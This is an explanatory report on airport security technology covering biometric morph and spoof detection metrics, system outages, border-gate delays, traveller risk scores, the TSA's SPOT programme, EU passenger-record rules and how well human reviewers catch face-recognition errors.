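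In August 2025, NIST published guidance on detecting morphs that compares two methods. Single-image detection examines only the suspect photograph. At a setting that wrongly flags 1% of genuine photographs, the best detectors caught up to 100% of morphs made with software they had trained on. On morphs from unfamiliar software, detection could fall well below 40%. Differential detection compares the suspect photograph with a picture known to be genuine, such as one taken live at the gate. The best of these detectors caught between 72% and 90% of morphs from a range of software. A real attacker is unlikely to use the software that the detector trained on, so the steadier results of differential detection are more useful for planning.

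Even so, a 1% false alert rate is too high for a busy border. At the example airport, checking every traveller would produce 1,000 false alerts a day. With one real morph a day and 90% detection, fewer than one alert in 1,000 would be correct. A passport office is a better place for the check because it can ask an applicant to come in for a new photograph without making anyone miss a flight. Better still, the office can take the photograph itself. Since May 2025, Germany has required passport photographs to come either from the passport office or from a registered photographer over a secure connection, which leaves applicants little opportunity to submit a morph.

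### What an attack detection test measures

ISO/IEC 30107-3 is the international standard for testing presentation attack detection. Its two main error rates have long names, attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) and bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER):

$$\text{APCER} = \frac{\text{attacks of one kind that the detector accepts as genuine}}{\text{all attacks of that kind}}$$

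$$\text{BPCER} = \frac{\text{genuine presentations that the detector rejects as attacks}}{\text{all genuine presentations}}$$

Under the standard, testers calculate APCER separately for each kind of attack because an average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a laboratory makes 100 attempts with each of five kinds of false face. If the detector stops every attempt with four kinds but accepts 30 of the 100 attempts with masks, the average error is 6%. An attacker who knows this will use a mask and succeed 30% of the time. Buyers should ask for the worst APCER, along with the BPCER at the same setting.

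A detector can reach an APCER of zero by rejecting everyone. At a BPCER of 1%, the example airport's staff doors would reject 200 genuine entries a day as attacks, in addition to ordinary non-matches. If real attacks came once a month, guards would deal with about 6,000 false alarms for each real attack.

APCER covers only the detector, but a false face also has to match the enrolled person. If the detector accepts 5% of masks and the matcher accepts 40% of those, about 2% of attempts open the door. To estimate how often an attack would open its doors, an airport needs the standard's separate measure of this combined result, the impostor attack presentation accept rate.

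ISO/IEC 30107-3 specifies how to run and report a test but sets no maximum error rate, so any pass mark comes from the laboratory or the buyer. The phrase "tested to ISO/IEC 30107-3" therefore doesn't by itself mean that a product passed. The result applies only to the tested version of the product and the kinds of attack the laboratory tried. If none of 150 attempts with one kind of mask succeeds, the true success rate could still be about 2%, and a better mask might succeed more often. The test doesn't cover morphs, or attackers who bypass the camera and feed a false image directly into the system.

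In 2023, NIST tested 82 software detectors that worked only with ordinary photographs and video. Results varied widely between algorithms and kinds of attack. An airport door may also have a depth or infrared sensor, so these results don't show how well a particular door detects attacks.

### When the whole system stops

A door system can fail even when the matcher works. A power cut stops the sensor and releases some locks. A network fault cuts the door off from the permission database, and if that database is corrupted, the door can reject everyone. Suppliers' systems can also fail. In September 2025, a ransomware attack disabled check-in and boarding software from Collins Aerospace. Staff at Heathrow, Brussels and Berlin airports had to process passengers by hand, and Brussels Airport asked airlines to cancel about half of one day's departures.

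In *Security Technologies Take Flight*, O'Rourke, an employee of an access control supplier, recommends backups for the host computer, database, communications and access points. These protect against a broken machine or cable, but they may not help when the main system and its backups all run the same faulty update.

Many door controllers store a local copy of the permission list so that they can work without the network. If the connection fails, they keep admitting workers whose badges the airport cancels afterwards. A sensible compromise is to let the copy expire after a few hours at the most sensitive doors and to post guards there with a current list of cancelled badges.

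Airports have to choose between fail-safe locks, which open when they lose power, and fail-secure locks, which stay shut. Magnetic locks are fail-safe because they need a current to hold the door. During a power cut, a fail-safe lock on a door to the airfield would let anyone through, while a fail-secure lock could keep out firefighters.

At most staff doors, security conflicts little with evacuation, because a fail-secure lock can block entry from outside while a mechanical handle still lets people leave from inside. The conflict is serious where the escape route leads into a secure area, such as an emergency exit from a departure lounge onto the apron where aircraft park. That door can't stay locked, because people must be able to get out of a burning terminal.

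US safety codes allow some exit doors to stay locked for 15 seconds after someone pushes the bar, but they must unlock immediately if the fire alarm sounds or the power fails. The delay gives guards time to respond to an ordinary breach, but an intruder can bypass it by setting off the fire alarm. Airports therefore need staff who can go to these exits during an alarm, keep evacuated passengers together and search the area before reopening it.

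Canadian rules require each airport operator to back up its identity database regularly and keep a plan for controlling access without the normal system. If the system fails, the operator must notify the transport minister and CATSA immediately, and notify the minister again if the failure will last more than 24 hours.

### Border gates and the Entry/Exit System

Britain's e-gates failed nationwide in late May 2023, at the start of a bank holiday weekend, and passengers queued for hours. They failed again at 7:44 p.m. on 7 May 2024 because of a network fault, and service resumed shortly after midnight. The fault affected more than 270 gates at 15 airports and rail terminals, so passengers couldn't simply use another hall. The Home Office said it had activated its contingency plan within six minutes and found no sign of a cyberattack.

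The European Union's Entry/Exit System caused delays without breaking down completely. For most non-EU visitors on short stays, it replaces passport stamps with an electronic record that includes a face image and, for those aged 12 or over, fingerprints. Countries began introducing it on 12 October 2025, with full operation due by 10 April 2026. Registering a visitor for the first time takes longer than stamping a passport, and nearly every visitor had to be registered in the first months.

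In December 2025, the airport lobby ACI Europe reported that border processing times had risen by up to 70% and that waits reached three hours at peak times. At that stage, border officers had to register only 10% of eligible travellers. ACI Europe blamed regular system outages, missing or unusable kiosks and too few border officers. It had reason to stress the staff shortage because airports don't employ the officers, but governments took the delays seriously too. At the end of December, Portugal suspended the system at Lisbon airport for three months after queues of several hours.

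The European Commission said in January 2026 that countries could still partly suspend the system for 90 days after the April deadline, and possibly for 60 more, which would cover the summer. Suspension shortens the queue, but officers lose the biometric check and have to go back to stamping passports. It also postpones some of the work, because a visitor who skips registration in July still has to register on a later trip.

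### Why fallback staff must be ready beforehand

Suppose that 1,200 travellers an hour reach passport control at the example airport. Gates handle most of them, and officers at five desks check the rest at one minute each. If the gates fail, each desk can still process only 60 people an hour. With $\lambda$ arrivals an hour, $c$ desks and $\mu$ travellers per desk per hour, the queue after $t$ hours is

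$$Q = (\lambda - c\mu)\,t$$

and a traveller who joins it then waits $Q/(c\mu)$ hours.

| Desks open from the start | Queue after two hours | Wait for the next person |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,800 | 6 hours |
| 10 | 1,200 | 2 hours |
| 15 | 600 | 40 minutes |
| 20 | 0 | little, if arrivals are even |

Calling officers in from home doesn't clear the queue. If 15 more arrive after 90 minutes, they will find 1,350 people waiting. The 20 desks can now keep up with new arrivals, but the queue stays at 1,350 and each newcomer waits more than an hour. Clearing the queue within an hour would take another 23 desks, which the hall probably doesn't have.

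Aircraft also arrive in bunches, so 20 desks would sometimes be too few. The airport needs enough working desks, and trained people already in the building who can leave other work within minutes to staff them. Airports and border forces should agree in advance who pays for the 15 officers who rarely staff a desk, because the expense seems wasteful when there is no outage.

By the same formula, slower checks can be as disruptive as a broken gate. If the Entry/Exit System lengthened each check by 70%, 20 desks would process about 706 travellers an hour instead of 1,200. After two hours, nearly 1,000 people would be waiting, and the next to arrive would wait almost an hour and a half, even with every machine working.

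### Two audits of the TSA's control over data

A biometric system also has to protect the images it collects, because stolen portraits could help an attacker make a false face or a morph, and a traveller can't replace a face like a password. An Inspector General audit from September 2026 found that the vendor of a TSA biometric checkpoint system could access and extract images of travellers' passports and driving licences without the agency's knowledge (Kimery, 2026, *DHS watchdog finds TSA lacked oversight of vendor access to passenger ID*). The audit reported no misuse, and the routine deletion of images worked. But deletion can't remove copies already taken, and an agency that doesn't know its vendor has access is unlikely to look for misuse.

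The public summary calls this a "significant weakness" in privacy protection, and the detailed findings are classified, according to *DHS Inspector General Finds That TSA is Not Properly Safeguarding Passenger Facial* (Cope and Ladun, 2026), a post for the digital rights group EFF. The audit was also due to examine whether face matching improves screening, which the oversight board's staff couldn't judge in 2025 because the TSA had no figures on impostors caught or missed, as Biometric Update reported.

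An earlier breach began with vendor access. DHS OIG (2020) found that Perceptics, a subcontractor on a CBP face recognition pilot, had copied travellers' images from an unencrypted device to its own network. Attackers then broke into that network and compromised about 184,000 images.

The second audit, published in October 2026, concerns the TSA's computer accounts. *DHS audit exposes TSA access control failures amid biometric expansion* (Kimery, 2026) describes serious weaknesses in how access to sensitive information is controlled. "Access control" here means control over who can log in to a system. The audit doesn't show that anyone could open an airport door or tamper with a checkpoint machine.

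Department of Homeland Security auditors sampled 362 of the 6,179 employees who left the TSA in fiscal 2024. According to ExecutiveGov's *TSA Tightens IT Access Controls After DHS OIG Audit* (2026), the agency didn't consistently disable accounts within the required three days. On average, it also exceeded the 30-minute limit for people dismissed for cause. Some accounts had unauthorised elevated permissions, and the TSA had missed yearly reviews on two critical systems. FedScoop's *TSA’s weak IT access controls increased likelihood of ‘catastrophic damage,’ watchdog finds* reports the auditors' warning that an attacker could use such weaknesses to cause serious or catastrophic damage. The audit also found that the agency had largely kept two of its access management platforms patched and correctly configured.

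The delays had much the same cause as late badge revocation. Personnel staff were slow to tell the people who controlled access. The TSA relied mostly on software that disables an account after a period without logins. This protects against forgotten accounts, but a former employee can keep an account active by continuing to log in. In July 2026, the agency introduced a process in which personnel staff report each departure to IT contacts, who request the account's closure. Airports could send the same notice to the badge office, so that one report closes the account and cancels the badge.

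## Risk scores that combine several signals

A risk score combines several signals into a number or category that estimates how much attention a traveller or vehicle needs. The signals might include a booking made that morning, a near match to a watchlist name, a plate reader's record of a car circling the terminal and a video alert for loitering. Several weak signals can add up to strong evidence, but a single mistake can also affect several signals, which then seem to confirm one another.

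Most public evidence on such scores covers behaviour and travel records. Adding plate sightings or video alerts brings in those systems' errors as well.

### Building a score

The simplest method gives each signal a fixed number of points. These points are invented:

| Signal | Points |
|---|---|
| Ticket bought on the day of travel | 10 |
| One-way ticket | 10 |
| Car passed the terminal four times in an hour | 15 |
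| Video alert for loitering | 15 |
| Near match to a watchlist name | 40 |

Suppose travellers who score at least 50 points get extra screening and those who score at least 80 are referred to the police. A man flying to his father's funeral buys a one-way ticket that morning. He waits by the entrance while his sister drives around looking for a parking space. He scores 50 and is searched.

A trained model learns the weights from past cases instead. In one common type, logistic regression, each signal $x_i$ has a weight $w_i$, and the weighted signals add up to the logarithm of the odds:

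$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w_0 + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_kx_k$$

More complex models can also learn how signals interact, for example that a one-way ticket is weak evidence of risk on a route popular with students moving abroad. But any trained model predicts whatever outcome is labeled a success in its training records. If those records show who was arrested, the model learns to predict arrests, and most people arrested at airports are not planning to attack an aircraft.

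An operator can select everyone who reaches a fixed score or a fixed number of people, such as the 100 highest scorers each day. With a fixed score, the workload varies from day to day. A fixed number makes staffing easier to plan, but it means selecting 100 people even on a day when nobody dangerous is travelling.

### Ranking people and estimating probabilities

A risk score can rank travellers correctly without giving the probability that any of them is a threat. Multiplying every score by ten, for example, would leave the ranking unchanged. Staff can use the ranking to decide whom to search first. To decide whether a stop is justified, they need a probability, because they have to weigh the stop against the harm of missing a threat.

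A score presented as a probability should be calibrated, meaning that about 10% of the cases scored 10% are real. Suppose customs officers search 1,000 travellers whom a model gives a 10% chance of carrying undeclared cash. If about 100 have it, the model is calibrated at that level. If only ten do, the model overstates the risk tenfold, although it may still rank travellers by risk extremely well. A model that gives every traveller the base rate is perfectly calibrated but can't help officers choose whom to search.

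Training often leaves risk scores that don't match the true probabilities. Real cases are so rare that developers may train a model on equal numbers of real and ordinary ones. If such a model gives a traveller a score of 90%, the signals have multiplied the odds of a real case by nine. If only 1 in 100,000 travellers is a real case, the same signals imply a probability of about 0.009%. The developer can correct for this, but an operator who sees only "90%" can't tell whether the score has been corrected.

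### Counting one fact twice

Let $T$ mean that the traveller is a real threat, $\bar T$ that they are not, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ that two signals are present. The odds after both signals are

$$\frac{P(T\mid s_1,s_2)}{P(\bar T\mid s_1,s_2)} = \frac{P(T)}{P(\bar T)}\times\frac{P(s_1\mid T)}{P(s_1\mid \bar T)}\times\frac{P(s_2\mid s_1,T)}{P(s_2\mid s_1,\bar T)}$$

The last fraction measures how much the second signal adds once the first is known. If the second signal only repeats the first, it appears whenever the first does, whether or not the person is a threat, so the fraction equals 1. A score that still multiplies by the second signal's full strength counts the same evidence twice.

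Take a base rate of 1 in 100,000 and a first signal that multiplies the odds by 50:

| Second signal | Total multiplier | Probability of a real threat |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of the first, also 50 | 2,500 | 2.4% |
| Overlaps with the first, adds 5 | 250 | 0.25% |
| Repeats the first, adds nothing | 50 | 0.05% |

Counting the repeated signal as independent therefore overstates the risk almost fiftyfold. If the score counted the same fact a third time, it would reach 56%, while the true risk would still be 0.05%.

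Shared databases make it easy to mistake several alerts from one source for independent evidence. Suppose a detective wrongly records a man as a suspect's associate. The man's name goes on a watchlist, his plate on a hotlist and his photograph into a face gallery. When he drives to the airport, the plate reader, the passenger name check and a concourse camera all raise alerts. Their agreement makes a misread plate or a chance resemblance very unlikely, but it adds no evidence that he is dangerous, because all three alerts stem from the detective's one report.

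Signals can also overlap because they share an innocent cause. In the points example, the funeral explains all four of the man's signals, but a system that adds points cannot allow for that. A trained model can learn to give overlapping signals less weight, but only if its data include enough cases where one signal appears without the other. A more dependable safeguard is to store the original source of each signal and count each source once.

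### The SPOT programme

The TSA's Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT) gave travellers points for their behaviour. Officers rather than software added up the points, but the programme is informative because it had thresholds, recorded outcomes and underwent a large validation study. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the evidence in *Aviation Security* (2013). Between 2007 and the report, the TSA had spent about $900 million on SPOT, which had about 3,000 officers at 176 airports.

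Pairs of officers watched the checkpoint queue for signs of stress, fear or deception. The TSA estimated that they needed less than 30 seconds to observe a traveller meaningfully. A traveller who passed the first points threshold got a pat-down, a bag search and a casual conversation, which took 13 minutes on average. Officers called the police if further suspicious behaviour took the traveller past a second threshold, and could also call them over a forged document or a serious prohibited item.

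The Department of Homeland Security's validation study, published in April 2011, compared 23,265 passengers chosen by SPOT with 71,589 chosen at random at 43 airports. SPOT was 4 to 52 times as likely as random selection to identify a "high-risk" passenger, depending on the outcome measured. High-risk outcomes included an arrest, a fraudulent document or a serious prohibited item.

GAO found that the comparison was unfair, particularly for arrests. Passengers chosen by SPOT already had enough points to pass the first threshold when their search began, while randomly chosen passengers had few or none. Both groups needed the same total before officers called the police, so the SPOT group was more likely to face police who could arrest them. The officers also knew how each passenger had been chosen and may have searched the random group less carefully. At one airport, officers made up numbers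 instead of following the random selection procedure.

The study also examined 41 behavioural indicators and found that 14 were associated with high-risk outcomes. When GAO extended the analysis to all the referrals, it found 18 such indicators, but also 20 that were more common among passengers without high-risk outcomes. Adding points for those 20 would make a risk score less accurate. These counts are uncertain because GAO considered the underlying database too unreliable for this kind of analysis.

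The Department rejected GAO's recommendation to limit funding. It said that GAO's statistical methods had introduced errors, that the study's flaws were too small to overturn its result, and that cutting one layer of security could weaken the others. It also objected to GAO's use of research on lie detection. Reviews covering more than 400 studies found that people detect lies with about 54% accuracy, barely better than chance. The Department argued that most of those experiments involved trivial lies, and that someone on a suicide mission would show much stronger fear.

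That objection has some merit, although GAO replied that the reviews included high-stakes cases, such as police interviews with an accused murderer. But if laboratory results don't apply to airports, they can't show that SPOT works there either. Many people in airports are afraid of flying or late for a plane, and the Department had no sound evidence that its officers could distinguish this stress from an attacker's. Even if SPOT did multiply the chance of finding an attacker by 52, a base rate of 1 in 100,000 would rise only to about 1 in 1,900.

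In fiscal 2011 and 2012, officers at 49 airports made about 61,000 referrals. They called the police in about 8,700 cases, and the police arrested 365 people, or one for every 167 referrals. Each arrest took about 36 hours of extra screening. The recorded reasons for arrest included outstanding warrants, suspected drugs and undeclared currency.

The scores also depended on the officer and the airport. Officers made between 0 and 26 referrals per 160 hours worked, and the airport explained more of this variation than any other factor GAO examined. Five of the 25 officers GAO interviewed said they had seen colleagues select passengers by race, national origin or appearance. GAO couldn't test these claims because the referral database didn't record race.

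HSToday reports that the TSA later cut its list of indicators from 96 to 36. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) checked all 178 sources the agency cited for the new list and found that 175 provided no valid evidence for the indicators they were meant to support. Most were news articles, opinion pieces, presentations or screenshots of medical websites. This left 28 of the 36 indicators without valid support. Those indicators may still work, but the agency had not shown that they do after ten years. It had also cut the number of specialist officers to about 2,660, mostly to save money, according to The Fiscal Times' *TSA Agents Ferreting Out Terrorists May Be Flying Blind*. In August 2017, the TSA began training screeners on the revised list.

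### Passenger records in the European Union

Airlines hold a passenger name record (PNR) for each booking, which can include the itinerary, contact and payment details, baggage, and the names of people travelling together. An EU directive requires airlines to send these records to national police units for flights into and out of the EU. The units compare the records with databases and with "pre-determined criteria", which Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, describes as profiles based on past investigations and intelligence. The criteria are meant to find people the police don't yet know about.

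In June 2022, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the directive in case C-817/19, brought by a Belgian human rights group. The judgment cites European Commission figures for 2018 and 2019 on people flagged by automated processing. Staff who reviewed the matches found that at least five in six were mistaken.

One correct match in six is a much higher precision than the 0.9% in the watchlist example, but the two figures measure different things. A match that passes review means the passenger fits a database entry or a profile, not that they have committed a crime. The one-in-six figure also combines database matches with profile matches, so it doesn't show how well the profiles work. Some of the errors probably come from bookings that lack a date of birth.

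The Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the directive but read it narrowly. Police units may compare the records only with databases of people or objects that are sought or under alert. According to the Court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), states may not apply the system to flights within the Union unless they face a genuine and present or foreseeable terrorist threat. The criteria must take account of facts in a passenger's favour as well as facts against them, which would be hard to do with a scoring system that can only add points.

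The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change their criteria or weights without human intervention or review. It gave the further reason that it may be impossible to find out why such a program produced a match. A model that the developer trains once and then freezes would not change its own criteria or weights, but a complex one could still be too opaque for a reviewer to check.

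Staff must review each match. According to the commentary *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, states have to give them clear, precise and objective criteria for this review, and the people affected must eventually learn enough to decide whether to go to court. Verfassungsblog notes that the Court did not say how many false matches would make a system disproportionate. That surely depends on what happens to the five people in six who are wrongly matched. They lose some privacy even if a clerk rejects the match before they land, and they may also miss a connecting flight if officers question them first.

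National practice has changed slowly. In 2023, most national laws still did not require police to notify people after a verified match. Belgium's Constitutional Court, which had referred the case, annulled parts of the Belgian law in October 2023. In March 2025, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, was still advising governments on how to comply.

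### Travel authorisations and American targeting

The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS), the EU's next screening system, was due to start in the last quarter of 2026. Visitors who don't need a visa will apply online before they travel. Software will compare each application with police and border databases and with risk indicators, which can combine age range, sex, nationality, place of residence, education and occupation. The system will automatically approve applications with no match. If there is a match, staff will check it, and a national office will decide whether to approve the application. The office is not allowed to refuse anyone automatically because of a risk indicator.

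These indicators describe groups, so they can single out many people who share only a profile. If 50,000 applicants fit an indicator and 2% of them would overstay, the indicator could be useful to statisticians and still be wrong about 49,000 people.

In the United States, CBP's Automated Targeting System compares travellers' bookings and passport details with watchlists and with rules based on intelligence and past cases. The Department of Homeland Security has said that the system gives cargo a numerical score but does not use one to determine a traveller's risk. A rule that sends someone to inspection also has a cut-off, as a score would, so the distinction matters less than it seems.

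The TSA's Quiet Skies programme used behaviour and travel patterns to pick out people who were not on any watchlist, according to the House Oversight Committee (2025). The Hill's *Noem ending TSA Quiet Skies traveler surveillance program* reports that undercover air marshals then watched them and noted details such as how close they stood to the boarding area. Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem ended the programme on 5 June 2025 but said the TSA would keep its other vetting functions.

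According to the Washington Examiner, Noem said Quiet Skies had cost about $200 million a year without stopping a single terrorist attack. She also accused the previous administration of using it against political opponents. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Thompson Statement on Kristi Noem Continuing to Play Politics* (2025) calls that accusation a lie. Political misuse would be a good reason to end even an accurate programme. The lack of foiled attacks is weaker evidence against Quiet Skies, because attacks on American aviation are so rare that even an excellent programme might stop none for many years.

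Years without an attack don't prove that a programme works. In 2017, GAO found that the TSA had data on the effectiveness of passenger prescreening, but none on that of behaviour detection or the air marshals.

### Testing a score when attacks are rare

If none of SPOT's 61,000 referrals involved an attacker, that result would be statistically compatible with any rate from zero to 1 in 20,000, which is five times the base rate of 1 in 100,000. The TSA also couldn't be sure how many referrals involved attackers, because other agencies rarely told it the outcome of the referrals they investigated for links to terrorism.

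Calibration is also hard to check. If a model gives each person in a group a 0.05% probability of being a real case, about one in 2,000 should be one, so finding 25 would require fully investigating about 50,000 people.

Agencies therefore test scores against outcomes that are more common than attacks, such as drugs or forged documents. This is reasonable for a customs service looking for drugs, but using the same test for attackers assumes that they resemble smugglers. A 2008 report for the Department of Defense, which GAO cites, criticised that assumption. The TSA planned to send actors through checkpoints under simulated stress, which could show whether officers notice the signs on their list, but not whether real attackers display them.

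Even good records of common offences can mislead, because officers find the most offences where they search the most. Suppose 1% of travellers on each of two routes carry undeclared goods, and customs officers search 900 people from one route and 100 from the other. They will find about nine offenders on the first route and one on the second. A model trained on those totals will rate the first route nine times as risky. If officers divide their searches according to those ratings, 90% will still go to the first route, and next month's records will seem to confirm the ratings.

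Dividing finds by searches removes the error in this example, since the rate is 1% on both routes. It is not enough when officers search one group more thoroughly, as they may have done in the SPOT study. Including inspection history in the score makes the problem worse if each inspection counts as a new reason for suspicion. The ETIAS regulation creates a similar risk because it lets officials base indicators on groups with abnormal refusal rates, and those indicators may then lead to more refusals in the same groups.

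Random searches can break this circle if officers search everyone equally carefully and don't know how each person was chosen. An agency that set aside 100 of its 1,000 daily searches for random selection would get about 36,500 unbiased results a year. That is plenty to measure an offence that one traveller in 100 commits, but it will reveal almost nothing about attacks, which are far rarer.

### What staff need to see besides the number

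A score of 50 doesn't tell an officer what to check. The display should break it down:

| Information | Invented example | Error it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | One-way ticket, circling car, loitering alert | One innocent cause behind several signals |
| Source | Name and plate alerts both come from the same police report | One fact counted twice |
| Age | Nobody has confirmed the list entry for 14 months | An entry that should have been removed |
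| Missing data | The booking has no date of birth | A name match that a birth date would rule out |

Missing data need particular care because systems treat them in opposite ways. A dangerous traveller can look safe if a points system gives no points for a record that failed to load, while a model that treats a lack of travel history as suspicious can rate a teenager on her first flight as dangerous. The display could show how much the missing data might change the score. In the points example, a near match to a watchlist name adds 40 points, and a date of birth that doesn't fit the entry would remove all of them.

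Software can explain a complex model's score by estimating how much each signal contributed. The explanation doesn't show that the underlying facts are true, so the officer still needs the source. Before relying on these explanations, an airport can test them by changing one signal in a set of saved cases. If the score changes but the explanation stays the same, staff shouldn't trust the explanation.

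## How well people catch the machine's errors

Airports rely on staff to catch all these systems' mistakes. This is reasonable for license plates, because an officer can compare the photograph with the text one character at a time. Police in Roseville rejected more than 1,000 misreads this way, although officers in Plymouth overlooked two clearly visible digits. Comparing two strangers' faces is much harder. Most of the evidence on face comparison comes from laboratories, with some from a passport office and London's streets, and very little from airport control rooms.

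### Matching unfamiliar faces

People recognise friends even in poor photographs, so they tend to overestimate how well they can match strangers' faces. Carragher and colleagues (2024) report in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* that the average person has an error rate of 10% to 30% in standard tests with unfamiliar faces. Bindemann, Fysh and colleagues (2016) report in *Matching Faces Against the Clock* an error rate of 10% to 20% even for good photographs taken on the same day.

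Professionals don't necessarily do better. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) tested staff at the Sydney passport office at their own desks. Students presented a card that brought up a photograph, either of themselves or of someone who looked similar, and the officer had ten seconds to accept or reject it. The 30 officers wrongly rejected 6% of the valid photographs and accepted 14% of the fraudulent ones.

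The test was easier than real work in some ways. The photographs were only a few days old. Each stand-in came from a group of just 17 students of the same sex, whereas a real impostor can look for a passport whose owner resembles them. About half the cards were fraudulent, so the officers had good reason to be suspicious.

In a second test, officers and untrained students compared new photographs with older ones. Across both groups, they recognised only 71% of the pairs that showed the same person and rejected 89% of those that showed different people. The officers took much longer to answer but were hardly more accurate. On a standard face matching test, officers averaged 79%, compared with 81% for the general public.

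Accuracy varied far more between individuals than between officers and students. Some officers made no errors, while others scored below 70% on tasks where guessing would score 50%. Length of service, which averaged more than eight years, made no difference. White and colleagues suggest that officers don't learn from experience because they rarely find out whether a decision was right. Nearly all the officers had also taken a short course on comparing faces part by part, but they did no better than the students.

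Other training can help. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which beginners improved when instructors told them to concentrate on particular features. Forensic facial examiners, who compare features methodically, do better than ordinary staff. In one study, combining a single examiner's judgement with an algorithm's gave perfect accuracy. But examiners need time, and they do worse when they have only two seconds to look, so they are better suited to checking a disputed passport than an alert about someone walking towards the exit.

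Staff make the most errors when they must pick a face from a list of candidates. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, a 2015 study, used real passport photographs and commercial software. Untrained people got more than half the lists wrong, and passport officers who checked about 60 such lists a day did no better.

Longer lists make the task even harder. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) describes an experiment in which Australian government face examiners made more false identifications and found fewer correct matches as the lists grew from 10 to 100 faces. In the case of Robert Williams, whom Michigan police wrongfully arrested, the examiner chose the ninth face on a list of 243.

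### A test on the algorithms' own errors

Researchers usually build face matching tests from pairs of faces that they think look alike. Edakoth and colleagues instead used pairs of different people that commercial algorithms had scored as similar. These are the errors a reviewer would encounter. The US Department of Homeland Security paid for the research.

For each of four commercial algorithms, the researchers found the thresholds that gave a false match rate (FMR) of one in 1,000, one in 10,000, one in 100,000 and one in a million. These thresholds marked off three intervals of similarity scores. From each interval, the researchers chose each algorithm's three highest-scoring pairs of different people, excluding twins. They also chose, for each algorithm, the three lowest-scoring pairs showing the same person that still cleared the strictest threshold.

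The reviewers were 801 volunteers with no training in face comparison. Each saw 12 pairs from one algorithm, nine of different people and three of the same person, and rated them on a seven-point scale from certainly different to certainly the same. They had no time limit and didn't see the algorithm's verdict. The researchers counted "not sure" as "different".

Reviewers wrongly accepted about 8.5% of the false matches in the lowest interval, about 10% in the middle one and 21% in the highest. They recognised only 67% of the genuine pairs. From the lowest interval to the highest, the share of false matches that reviewers missed more than doubled, while the share they caught fell from about 91% to 79%. The paper therefore overstates the decline when it says at one point that reviewers' detection of false positives "dropped by more than half" at the strictest setting.

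A stricter threshold removes the least similar pairs first, so the errors that remain are the closest lookalikes. These are harder for people to catch because people and algorithms agree to a fair extent about who looks alike. Better algorithms have a similar effect. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* summarises an Australian study by Clothier and colleagues, which found that newer software filled its candidate lists with more convincing wrong faces. Examiners then made more mistakes, whether or not the right person was on the list.

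This doesn't make a loose threshold safer. Let $m_i$ be the share of comparisons between strangers that score in interval $i$, and $r_i$ the share of those that a reviewer accepts. The rate of false matches that get past both the machine and the reviewer is the sum over all the intervals above the threshold:

$$\text{combined FMR} = \sum_i m_i\,r_i$$

Of a million comparisons at a threshold of one in 1,000, the lowest interval contains 900, the middle one 90 and the highest 9, and 1 falls above all three. The study didn't test pairs in that last group, so the table is based on the assumption that reviewers accept all of them.

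| Threshold set for an FMR of | Machine's false matches per million comparisons | Left after review | Share the reviewer misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 88 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 12 | 12% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 3 | 29% |
| 1 in a million | 1 | at most 1 | not measured |

Tightening the threshold from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000 cuts the number of false matches that get past reviewers from 88 to about 3, even though the share they miss triples. An airport should therefore not loosen its threshold to make the reviewer's job easier, or assume that a reviewer who caught 91% of errors under an old setting will catch the same share under a stricter one.

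The study's percentages could be too high or too low for an airport. The researchers picked the hardest pairs in each interval, so reviewers would catch more errors among typical pairs. Three-quarters of the pairs showed different people, which may have encouraged reviewers to answer "different" and so lowered the 67%. But the images were sharp and evenly lit, unlike those from a concourse camera, and they came from only about 2,100 people, whereas a larger collection would contain closer lookalikes.

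Even so, the results cast doubt on the earlier assumption that the example airport's reviewer would confirm 90% of correct watchlist alerts and reject 95% of false ones. If reviewers instead confirmed 67% of the 0.9 correct alerts a day and 21% of the 100 false ones, about 0.6 correct and 21 false alerts would remain. Precision would be 2.8% instead of 14%, too low to justify a stop under the costs in that example.

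### When people see the machine's answer

Operators receive an alert only when the machine has found a match, so they know its result before they check it. This can lead to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself.

Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, showed people pairs of faces with an on-screen label that was wrong a fifth of the time. People were less accurate on the wrongly labelled pairs, even when told to ignore the labels. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020), Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin found that a "match" verdict made people more likely to answer "match", whether they thought it came from a computer or another person.

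*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) provides the clearest measurement, because each of its 129 participants judged every pair of faces twice, first alone and then after seeing the machine's answer. Their accuracy rose from 65% to 79%. The machine alone was right 92% of the time, and the participants knew this. They did worse than the machine partly because they overruled some of its correct answers.

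The simulated system was wrong about six of the 78 pairs. Its answer led participants to abandon a correct judgement in 138 of 774 such cases, or 18%. They did so 33% of the time when their first answer had been a guess but only 7% when they had felt certain. The experiment probably exaggerates the effect, because the faces disappeared from the screen before the machine's answer appeared, whereas an operator can look again.

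Researchers often find that a person and a machine together can do worse than the machine alone. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) gave participants answers from a system that made no errors on the test, and still nobody scored 100%. An alert reviewer's job is to spare innocent people a stop, so average accuracy isn't the best measure of their performance. A reviewer who catches only half the false alerts may be worth having, but judging this also requires counting the correct alerts the reviewer dismisses.

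Changing how the machine's results are presented has done little to improve people's accuracy. In Mueller and colleagues' experiments, replacing a bare verdict with a similarity score left accuracy unchanged, although the bare verdict made people more likely to answer "match" and overconfident about difficult pairs. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) told participants that the system was either 95% or 70% accurate, when its accuracy was always about 93%. Those given the lower figure followed the machine less often both when it was wrong and when it was right, so their overall accuracy was about the same.

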